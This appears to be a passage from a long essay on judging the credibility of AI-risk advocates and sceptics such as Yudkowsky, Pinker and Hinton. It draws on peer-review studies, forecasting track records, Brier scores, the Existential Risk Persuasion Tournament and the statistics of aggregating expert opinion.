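In 2016 the foundation he then directed, Open Philanthropy, tried to get expert appraisals of MIRI, as the institute was now called. MIRI chose five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) reviewed the papers. MIRI (2016) itself described the outside reviews as generally negative. The foundation's summary was that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years, and that a supervised one would have produced substantially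 more. The reviewer of one paper, however, thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Newer staff did most of the work, so the reviews are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's own ability.

The foundation had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to judge the work. The adviser who had thought about such questions longest, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic about it. He may have understood it better than the others, as the foundation suggested, or the people who spend years on a question may be those who already share its assumptions. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That may well have been true, but it also meant that bad reviews could only be weak evidence against MIRI.

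The foundation gave $500,000 despite its reservations. The next year, Open Philanthropy (2017) granted $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance. It did so largely because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of a newer result. When so few people can judge a body of work, its reputation can depend on which of them a funder asks.

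### A self-taught philosopher before a referee

Yudkowsky regards decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, as his main area of research. He and Nate Soares of MIRI submitted a paper on their "functional decision theory" to a philosophy journal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who also works on decision theory, refereed the paper and later published his comments in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

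The theory is easiest to understand through a puzzle. A demon who predicts people's choices very reliably sets out two transparent boxes. The left box contains $1,000. The right box contains $1 million if she has predicted that the player will take only that box, and nothing if she has predicted that he will take both. Under causal decision theory, the most popular decision theory among philosophers, the player should compare what each act would cause. The money is already in place, so he always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only the right box leaves with $1 million.

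Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. On their theory, the player should ask what would happen if the theory recommended each choice. If it recommended taking both boxes, the demon would have foreseen this and put nothing in the right-hand box. So the player should take only the right-hand box, even if he can see a million dollars in it and $1,000 beside it. By the same reasoning, someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people they know will never pay.

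Schwarz thinks these recommendations are insane. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts, and says that his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper. His reasons were about how Yudkowsky and Soares had argued:

- They often ran together what would happen if the player took one box and what would happen if the theory recommended it.
- They did not explain how to calculate with the second idea. It requires supposing that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not in fact give, and by ordinary logic anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood.
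- They said that a known theorem supporting causal decision theory could be adapted to theirs, although their theory seems to break the first conditions of that theorem.
- They did not mention two similar proposals, by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.
- Their criticisms of rival theories were mostly unoriginal, superficial or wrong.

Schwarz expects a publishable paper to make a significant point, be clear, be correctly placed in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, and denied that the journal had rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

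This verdict came up again in an argument over a post called "Eliezer Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong". The post, by a philosophy undergraduate, gave three examples. One was functional decision theory, and another was Yudkowsky's confidence that animals are not conscious, which few experts share. The third concerned "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Yudkowsky had written that people who infer from the possibility of zombies that consciousness is not physical are called epiphenomenalists, a term for those who think consciousness has no physical effects. The undergraduate replied that the correct term is non-physicalists, many of whom think consciousness does have effects.

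A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was wrong about zombies and far too confident on all three topics. But he said that the mistake about zombies was subtle, that at least one serious philosopher had long denied that animals are conscious, and that the post was unfair about decision theory. Leading philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions. He called it a "genuinely exceptional achievement" for people with no formal training in philosophy to write something that a referee of Schwarz's standing thought potentially publishable. The post's author answered that he knew a second-year student with five or six published papers. The commenter replied that those had probably appeared in lesser journals, and that proposing a fundamental theory is harder than finding a small flaw in someone else's. He added that the *Journal of Philosophy*,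 one of the best in the field, had published a defence of functional decision theory by Soares and a philosophy professor, Ben Levinstein.

Yudkowsky replied that the post had misrepresented his argument about zombies, and that its author had attacked him personally before showing that he had made any error. Another commenter objected that three examples from a long career can't establish that he is "frequently" wrong. That is right, although decision theory, at least, was not cherry-picked, since Yudkowsky considers it his own field.

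The episode is good evidence that Yudkowsky can do philosophy, because he and Soares made a point that a specialist found significant, and few people without training manage that. It also shows what he lost by teaching himself, since a supervisor would probably have sent him to read Gauthier and Fisher. It doesn't settle whether the theory is correct. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many rationalists take the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists do not. But no experiment can show whether to pay the blackmailer, so the decision theorists' rejection of the theory is weaker evidence than engineers' rejection of a bridge design would be.

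None of this is evidence about how companies' training methods shape an AI's goals, or how soon anyone would notice a dangerous one. Reading Schwarz should ease doubts about whether Yudkowsky can reason carefully about abstract questions, but it gives little reason to trust his AI forecasts more or less. The one exception is that his three overconfident opinions in philosophy are a mild warning that he may be overconfident about AI too.

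### What one acceptance or rejection is worth

Rejection by a very selective journal is weak evidence that a paper is poor. Suppose such a journal accepts 10% of good papers and 2% of poor ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a paper is good should rise to 83% if the journal accepts it, but fall only to 48% if the journal rejects it.

Chance also plays a large part in these decisions. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where a paper can make a young researcher's career, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and looked back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021, in which the committees did not know that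 another committee had the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers. In 2021 a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate in a simulation, so the result was probably not a fluke of that year's papers.

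Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. When they counted citations seven years later, higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. The reviewers had been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best.

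The problem has probably become worse. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in 2027. They fitted a model to the public first-round scores and simulated each year's selection. In the simulation for 2023, reviewers rejected one in eight of the papers that belonged in the top tenth. For 2027 they rejected one in four, and only 47% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again by new reviewers, compared with 32% if papers were picked at random. These figures leave out what reviewers learn from authors' replies, which might improve the real selection.

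One paper's acceptance or rejection should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of its author. A long record is much better evidence, because nobody gets fifty papers accepted by luck. This gives Hinton, Bengio and LeCun an advantage over Yudkowsky on questions about neural networks. But a long record does not correct for errors that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

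### Judging outside one's field

Even an outstanding record shows expertise only in the field where someone earned it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" in 2019 for judging outside one's field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. People who do this often don't notice, because they know enough to form an opinion but not enough to see what it leaves out.

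Ballantyne adds that many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Nearly every expert who addresses such a question trespasses at some point on a field outside their own. AI risk is a clear example, since it involves governments, armies and markets as well as machine learning.

A self-taught theorist such as Yudkowsky has no official field, though the paper on decision theory gives him some claim to expertise in it. He goes outside that field when he predicts what deep learning will produce, which his critic in the MIRI fundraising thread objected to, and when he predicts that no government could stop a hostile AI.

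Machine-learning researchers are experts on the first of those subjects but are outside their expertise when they speak about the second. Anyone who discounts Hinton's alarm for this reason has to discount LeCun's lack of alarm by the same amount.

Pinker knows a great deal about human minds. When an advocate argues from how intelligent people behave to how an intelligent machine would, Pinker may see a flaw that an engineer would miss. That knowledge doesn't help him judge what goals a neural network acquires in training. The same is true of Alexander, a psychiatrist on the other side of the debate.

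People who speak outside their field can be right, and if nobody did so, nobody could answer a question that spans so many fields. A listener can trust each speaker most on the steps of the argument closest to the speaker's own work, and ask whom they consulted about the other steps. An advocate who has had a biologist check their claims about biology deserves more trust on those claims than one who has only read about the subject.

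### Does building AI qualify someone to judge its safety?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts on safety because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. A software developer is not necessarily an expert on security, and someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put emergency exits. He also complains that people listen to psychologists and web developers on AI safety, when nobody would ask a lawyer about cancer.

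Improving image recognition takes different skills from working out how an AI system could deceive its makers. A researcher who has spent twenty years on image recognition may never have studied deception. If she says she isn't worried about it, her prizes in image recognition are little evidence that she is right.

But his comparisons rely on fields that have learned from their failures. Fire engineers know where to put exits because buildings have burned down and investigators have counted who got out. Cancer doctors see which patients recover. No one has seen a superhuman AI escape control, or a safety method prevent it. Yampolskiy himself says nobody can test such systems for safety yet because they don't exist. A safety researcher's credentials therefore show that other safety researchers respect her work. Most of them probably entered the field because they were already worried, so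 their respect is weak evidence that the worry is justified.

Safety researchers can test today's systems and find out fairly quickly whether a method for detecting deception works on a particular model. Their credentials are good evidence on such matters, and better evidence than those of a researcher who only makes models more capable. But their credentials become less informative as the claims move towards systems that nobody has built. The same is true of people who build AI systems, who get excellent feedback on whether their systems work but none on whether a much more powerful one would kill them.

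Yampolskiy says that a lack of formal training should significantly reduce the weight of someone's opinion, on either side. That rule also applies to some of his allies, such as Yudkowsky, who has no formal training in AI safety. Yudkowsky was writing about the subject before universities taught it, which explains why he lacks the credential but doesn't make up for it.

### When Hinton and Bengio took up the concern

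Karnofsky complained in 2012 that nobody of great standing endorsed the institute's claims. After Hinton and Bengio began warning of the risks in 2023, critics could no longer make that objection to the general concern about AI.

The warnings from Hinton and Bengio don't show that Yudkowsky had been right for the right reasons. They may have changed their minds because AI systems had become much more capable, in which case their earlier silence was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

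The warnings are also weak evidence for any particular probability. Suppose a well-informed researcher is four times as likely to speak out if the evidence points to a 20% chance of catastrophe as if it points to 0.1%. Her warning should then shift a listener considerably from the lower figure towards the higher. But a researcher who thinks the chance is 20% has nearly as much reason to warn people as one who thinks it is 90%, so a warning hardly helps the listener choose between those two figures.

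The two men won their prizes for making neural networks work, but whether the risk is closer to 20% or 90% depends mostly on questions outside that field. Surveys of many researchers are a better guide to opinion in the field than the views of these two and LeCun. Hinton's range of 10% to 50% is very wide for someone who understands the technology so well. Deferring to him means rejecting both the sceptics' claim that the risk is negligible and Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

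## What a record of past predictions shows

An advocate's past predictions can help show whether he is ignorant or biased. Ignorance and motivated reasoning both lead to wrong forecasts, so a good record is evidence against both. A bad record suggests bias if the errors mostly run in one direction, and ignorance if they run in both. For example, if an advocate gave an average probability of 40% to a hundred alarming developments and only 20 happened, his errors lean towards alarm.

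The record must include all of an advocate's predictions, since almost anyone who has made fifty has made a few embarrassing ones. The advocate must have stated them before the outcome, with probabilities, and clearly enough that nobody can dispute whether they came true. "AI will soon change everything" is too vague to score. The scorer must also apply the same standard to friends and opponents.

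The usual rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared gap between the forecaster's probabilities and these outcomes, so lower is better. Suppose that seven out of ten events happen:

| What the forecaster said | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for all ten | 0.30 |
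| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that happened, 20% for the other three | 0.019 |

Suppose 70% of the events in a set happened. A forecaster who said 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who said 100% every time was right more often than not, but has a worse Brier score than someone who said 50% every time.

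Exaggerating also makes the score worse on average. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p* should expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on what she announces, and the first is zero only if she announces what she believes.

### Twenty years of expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept records of this kind for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. Most questions had three possible answers, such as that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock asked people about their own specialities and about regions they knew only from general reading. He compared their forecasts with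 those produced by crude rules, such as always predicting more of the same.

On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, and they did worse than simple extrapolation. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-read people from other fields. A doctorate or long experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

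How people thought mattered more. Those who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and often qualified their claims, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. This is a reason to be equally wary of an advocate who relates everything to superintelligence and a sceptic who puts every fear of a new technology down to people's habit of panicking. Fame should make listeners a little more doubtful of Yudkowsky, Pinker, Hinton and LeCun alike, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

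### The case against Yudkowsky's record

Nobody has scored Yudkowsky's predictions in this way. The best-known attempt to assess them is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in which Garfinkel describes six cases he considers dramatic and overconfident. He still takes the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from AI with unintended aims at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and called that extremely high.

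The oldest case concerns nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Yudkowsky guessed, in an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it and that humanity would probably not survive. He hoped superintelligent AI would come first, and Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

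In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though this was presented as only a guess that depended on funding. The institute announced a programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky seemed to think his theory of AI would allow a very small, brilliant team to build such a system. Garfinkel thinks the technical papers have not held up well because, as far as he knows, nobody has built anything significant on them, but he admits that he had not properly read them.

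In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a team that finds some deep insights, goes into a basement with little computing power, and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI's abilities would then explode. Hanson asked whether this meant economic output would grow by a factor of 100 billion billion in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except for the last stage, once the AI had nanotechnology.

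His reasons included that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small improvement in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Hanson thought progress would depend much more on computing power and accumulated content, roughly what engineers now call data. Garfinkel thinks deep learning, which needs enormous amounts of both, fits Hanson's view better.

Two cases concern the strength of arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments at the time had gaps too large to support that figure. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about consistent preferences. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea will keep paying a little for each swap until his money runs out. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences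 avoid such traps chooses as if he were maximising some numerical score. The conclusion drawn from this is that a very capable AI would also act like a maximiser, which sounds dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour at all maximises some score, so the theorem is of very little use in predicting what an AI will do.

Finally, Garfinkel says that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this mixed record into account, and that Yudkowsky tends to write as if it were very good.

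### What the six cases can support

Only the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 forecast had dates that have passed, and neither came with a probability. Readers can't decide whether Yudkowsky trusted the coherence arguments too much without assessing those arguments themselves, which checking his track record was supposed to make unnecessary.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked". He expected a full survey to give a better impression of Yudkowsky and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already enjoys great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. That is a fair reason to publish the list, but Garfinkel chose the cases for being dramatic, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong or which way his errors lean.

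At least one of Yudkowsky's large errors was to underestimate AI. He doubted for years that neural networks had much potential. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had advanced much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. This admission also weakens Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky ignores his failed predictions.

Many of Yudkowsky's defenders objected to using views he held at 20 and has since disowned. One compared it to digging up a school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that age start an organisation to prevent the extinction they foresee, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. A commenter pointed out that a failed prediction deserves less weight because it is twenty years old, but not because its author disowned it after it failed, since anyone could clear their record that way.

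The writer Gwern, who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought Hanson's side of the 2008 debate had held up worse. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts, which now looks like a dead end. Gwern argued that Hanson had also backed small models built for individual problems, whereas a few simple, general designs have taken over one field after another. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had not done well, but replied that this did not vindicate Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement. Gwern's description of modern AI includes vastly more computing power, which Hanson had stressed. Christiano, who also joined the discussion, thought Hanson had been closer to right about how gradual and widespread progress would be, but that his dates looked bad.

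Gwern also gave Yudkowsky credit for seeing early that AI would matter, since so many researchers have moved towards his view. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invades Ukraine, other people raise their estimates, but these stay much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster noticed something they missed, but their new estimates may still be better than his. Another commenter questioned how much Yudkowsky had seen first. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky suggested letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom pointed out that a highly intelligent system need not act morally.

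Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. His examples were the ones that came to mind after reading old documents, and he thought he might drop the one about coherence. He still held that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The evidence is better for overconfidence than for bias. Yudkowsky twice gave dates for world-transforming technology and was wrong both times. That is a reason to discount his present confidence, but two old cases aren't enough to determine by how much.

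### A forecast with numbers on both sides

Yudkowsky and Christiano later produced something much closer to a fair test. Christiano expects more gradual progress than Yudkowsky does, and in November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be resolved soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. Christiano reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests held by then.

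In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. DeepMind announced its result in Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Neither system solved the hardest problem, as Christiano had expected when he put the chance at 4%.

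Christiano had worked out beforehand how much the result should change an observer's trust in the two men. He had given an AI an 8% chance of winning gold and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have trusted Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. A commenter objected that doubling was far too strong when neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

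Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's, but he gave the gold medal only a 16% chance. His Brier score on this question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 either would have got by saying 50%. Several commenters had put the chance higher than either of them. Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

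Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he had also said that losing would raise his estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. A forecaster who says in advance how a result would change his mind lets listeners check whether he is reasoning from evidence.

### Pinker's doubts and Alexander's dates

Sceptics also have a record of past predictions. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander lists three occasions when, by his account, Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. In 2019, around the time of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both men took part in a debate about whether larger models would correctly answer questions that the models of the day got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table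 if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander argued that they would, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

The doubts of 2019 and 2022, as Alexander reports them, were clearly wrong. GPT-4 could add two and one, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's 2023 remark is harder to judge, because "exponentially" describes the shape of a curve and he did not say what he was measuring. If he meant that progress would soon level off, he was also wrong about that.

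Alexander's list has some of the same faults as Garfinkel's. Alexander, an opponent, chose three remarks from several years of Pinker's writing and talking, and none of them came with a probability. Anyone who dismisses one list as cherry-picking should also dismiss the other. But Pinker's misses are recent and concern the technology now in dispute, and he was an eminent scientist in his sixties when he made them, so youth can't excuse them.

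Pinker's errors are about what AI can do, not whether it is dangerous. His poor record on capabilities is a good reason to ignore his reassurance when it rests on the idea that AI is about to stop improving, but he could still be right that a very capable AI would have no reason to kill anyone.

Pinker held Alexander to the title of *AI 2027*. Writing in late November 2026, he noted that 2027 was about six weeks away and that its authors had called it their "modal (most likely) year" when they published it. He acknowledged that their medians were "somewhat longer". If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her mode, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will happen in another year or never. Her median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

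"AI 2027" dates the arrival of AI that surpasses people to 2027 and the extinction in its darker ending to 2030, so nobody can score the forecast yet. If 2027 passes without such an AI, that will count modestly against the authors, since they already thought a later date at least as likely. Pinker could fairly complain that a single year in a title sounds much more definite than the probabilities behind it.

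### The tournament on human extinction

In 2022 researchers including Tetlock compared worried and unworried forecasters on the same questions. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants gave probabilities on 172 questions and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other.

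Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while its domain experts put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The year after the tournament, its organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried people to study why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

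By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
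| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Christiano's method of comparing forecasters helps estimate how much this favours the experts, who gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would give the experts an advantage of about 65 to one if the results were independent, but they largely reflected the same surprise, that language models improved very fast. The real advantage is probably nearer to that from a single question, between two and four to one.

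Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. Their fears about AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect their own subject to move fast.

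Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical member of each group did not beat a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the early questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-term fears to trust, but the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried. Sceptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general skill as proof that the group's 0.38% estimate is right, nor can advocates claim that the best forecasters share their fears. The near-zero correlations are compatible with the experts' better results on AI, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

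### Why survival proves little

The lack of correlation in the tournament should not be very surprising. People build forecasting records on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble earlier ones, such as how fast test scores will rise. Someone could predict those very well and still have no idea whether an AI far more capable than its makers would turn on them.

Our survival so far is hardly evidence for or against the claim that AI will eventually kill everyone. Suppose an advocate thinks this is 90% likely, but gave only a 2% chance that it would have happened by now. He gave a 98% chance that we would still be here, and a sceptic gave almost 100%. A listener who thought each equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic by 50.5% to 49.5%. Survival is much stronger evidence against someone who predicted an early date. If a forecaster had put the chance of extinction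 by 2010 at 90%, the same listener's confidence in her view should have fallen from 50% to 9% once 2010 had passed.

Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which of the tournament's two groups forecast better. If humanity reaches that date, the result will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to one. It would count about a hundred to one against someone who had said 99%, so near-certainty is the easiest of these positions to refute, though only after the date has passed.

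Sceptics also point out that every past prediction of human extinction has failed. These failures are useful evidence about the habits of people who make such predictions, but they can't show that no such prediction will ever come true, because nobody would be left to record a success.

### Has Yudkowsky changed his mind enough?

When a forecaster's main prediction can't be scored, a listener can still check whether the forecaster responds to what happens in the meantime. Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *More Was Possible* (2025). She too worries about superintelligent AI, but she says the two are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence doesn't change what they already believed.

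In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about AI that programmers would code by hand, and he expected it to leap almost overnight from below human level to far above it. Instead, companies developed deep learning systems, which gain their abilities from training on vast amounts of data and have improved fairly predictably as companies have added computing power. Yudkowsky's conclusion has stayed the same. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She notes that the book gives the fact that engineers now "grow" AI systems as a reason to expect alien aims, but Yudkowsky already expected alien aims in 2006, when he thought people would design the systems piece by piece.

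Collier's point about growing has force. If Yudkowsky would have predicted alien aims for either kind of AI, then learning which kind companies build should not make him more confident. But a conclusion can also still hold after the technology changes because it never depended on the technology. Max Harms, who works on AI safety himself, gives roughly this answer in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He argues that the book's case does not require a sudden leap, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their fictional scenario around an AI that can't improve itself much.

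Collier thinks gradual progress would give people more than one attempt, because they could learn from their failures with weaker systems. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late, when engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions but still have only one chance. He agrees that slow progress helps, but he doesn't think practice on systems too weak to take over the world is the same as a second attempt with one that could.

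Harms shows that the danger could remain without a sudden leap, but not that near-certainty of disaster would still be justified. Gradual progress gives people more time to notice trouble and more chances to learn, so someone who comes to expect it should become less confident of disaster unless something else has raised his confidence. Yudkowsky instead became more confident, going from around 50% in the early 2010s to near-certainty by 2022. A fair critic would ask him which observations raised his estimate and what he would have had to see for it to fall.

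### Ideas worth hearing and probabilities worth trusting

Much of the argument under Garfinkel's post came from people answering different questions. One commenter, a researcher in the field, called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. People with no embarrassing predictions have often made no large claims, so counting only misses favours those who say little. Garfinkel had disputed only whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight, and he replied that this is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative.

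They also disagreed about how much the probabilities matter. The researcher suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind a project and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder could halve his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and give the others 70%. She would arrive at about 20%, twice the figure she would get by ignoring him. The researcher thought that a factor of two seldom changes a funding decision, given the other uncertainties.

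Another commenter answered that some decisions depend heavily on the probability that AI will kill everyone. If it is 99.99%, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If it is 50%, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in half of all cases. A funder splitting money between AI and pandemics would divide it very differently at 50% than at 99.99%.

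A researcher deciding which problems to study can therefore learn from Yudkowsky without accepting his near-certainty. The funder, however, has to settle on a probability, and Yudkowsky's record provides no good reason to adopt his. Similarly, Pinker's forecasts about language models were wrong, but advocates should still answer his argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

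## What agreement and disagreement among AI researchers show

A funder who needs a probability, and finds no single forecaster whose figure she should adopt, may go by what most experts think. This can work well. Suppose each of 101 experts has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 68% for a group of five such experts. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as more experts join, provided that each is right more often than not and that they err independently.

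Real experts rarely err independently. In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's thousand disciples believe whatever he says, so their opinions count as one. Most groups fall somewhere between these disciples and Condorcet's voters, who err independently of each other.

### How many opinions a hundred experts are worth

Suppose *n* experts each give an estimate, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The error of their average has the variance

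σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent experts would have the variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8.

| Experts | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
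| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

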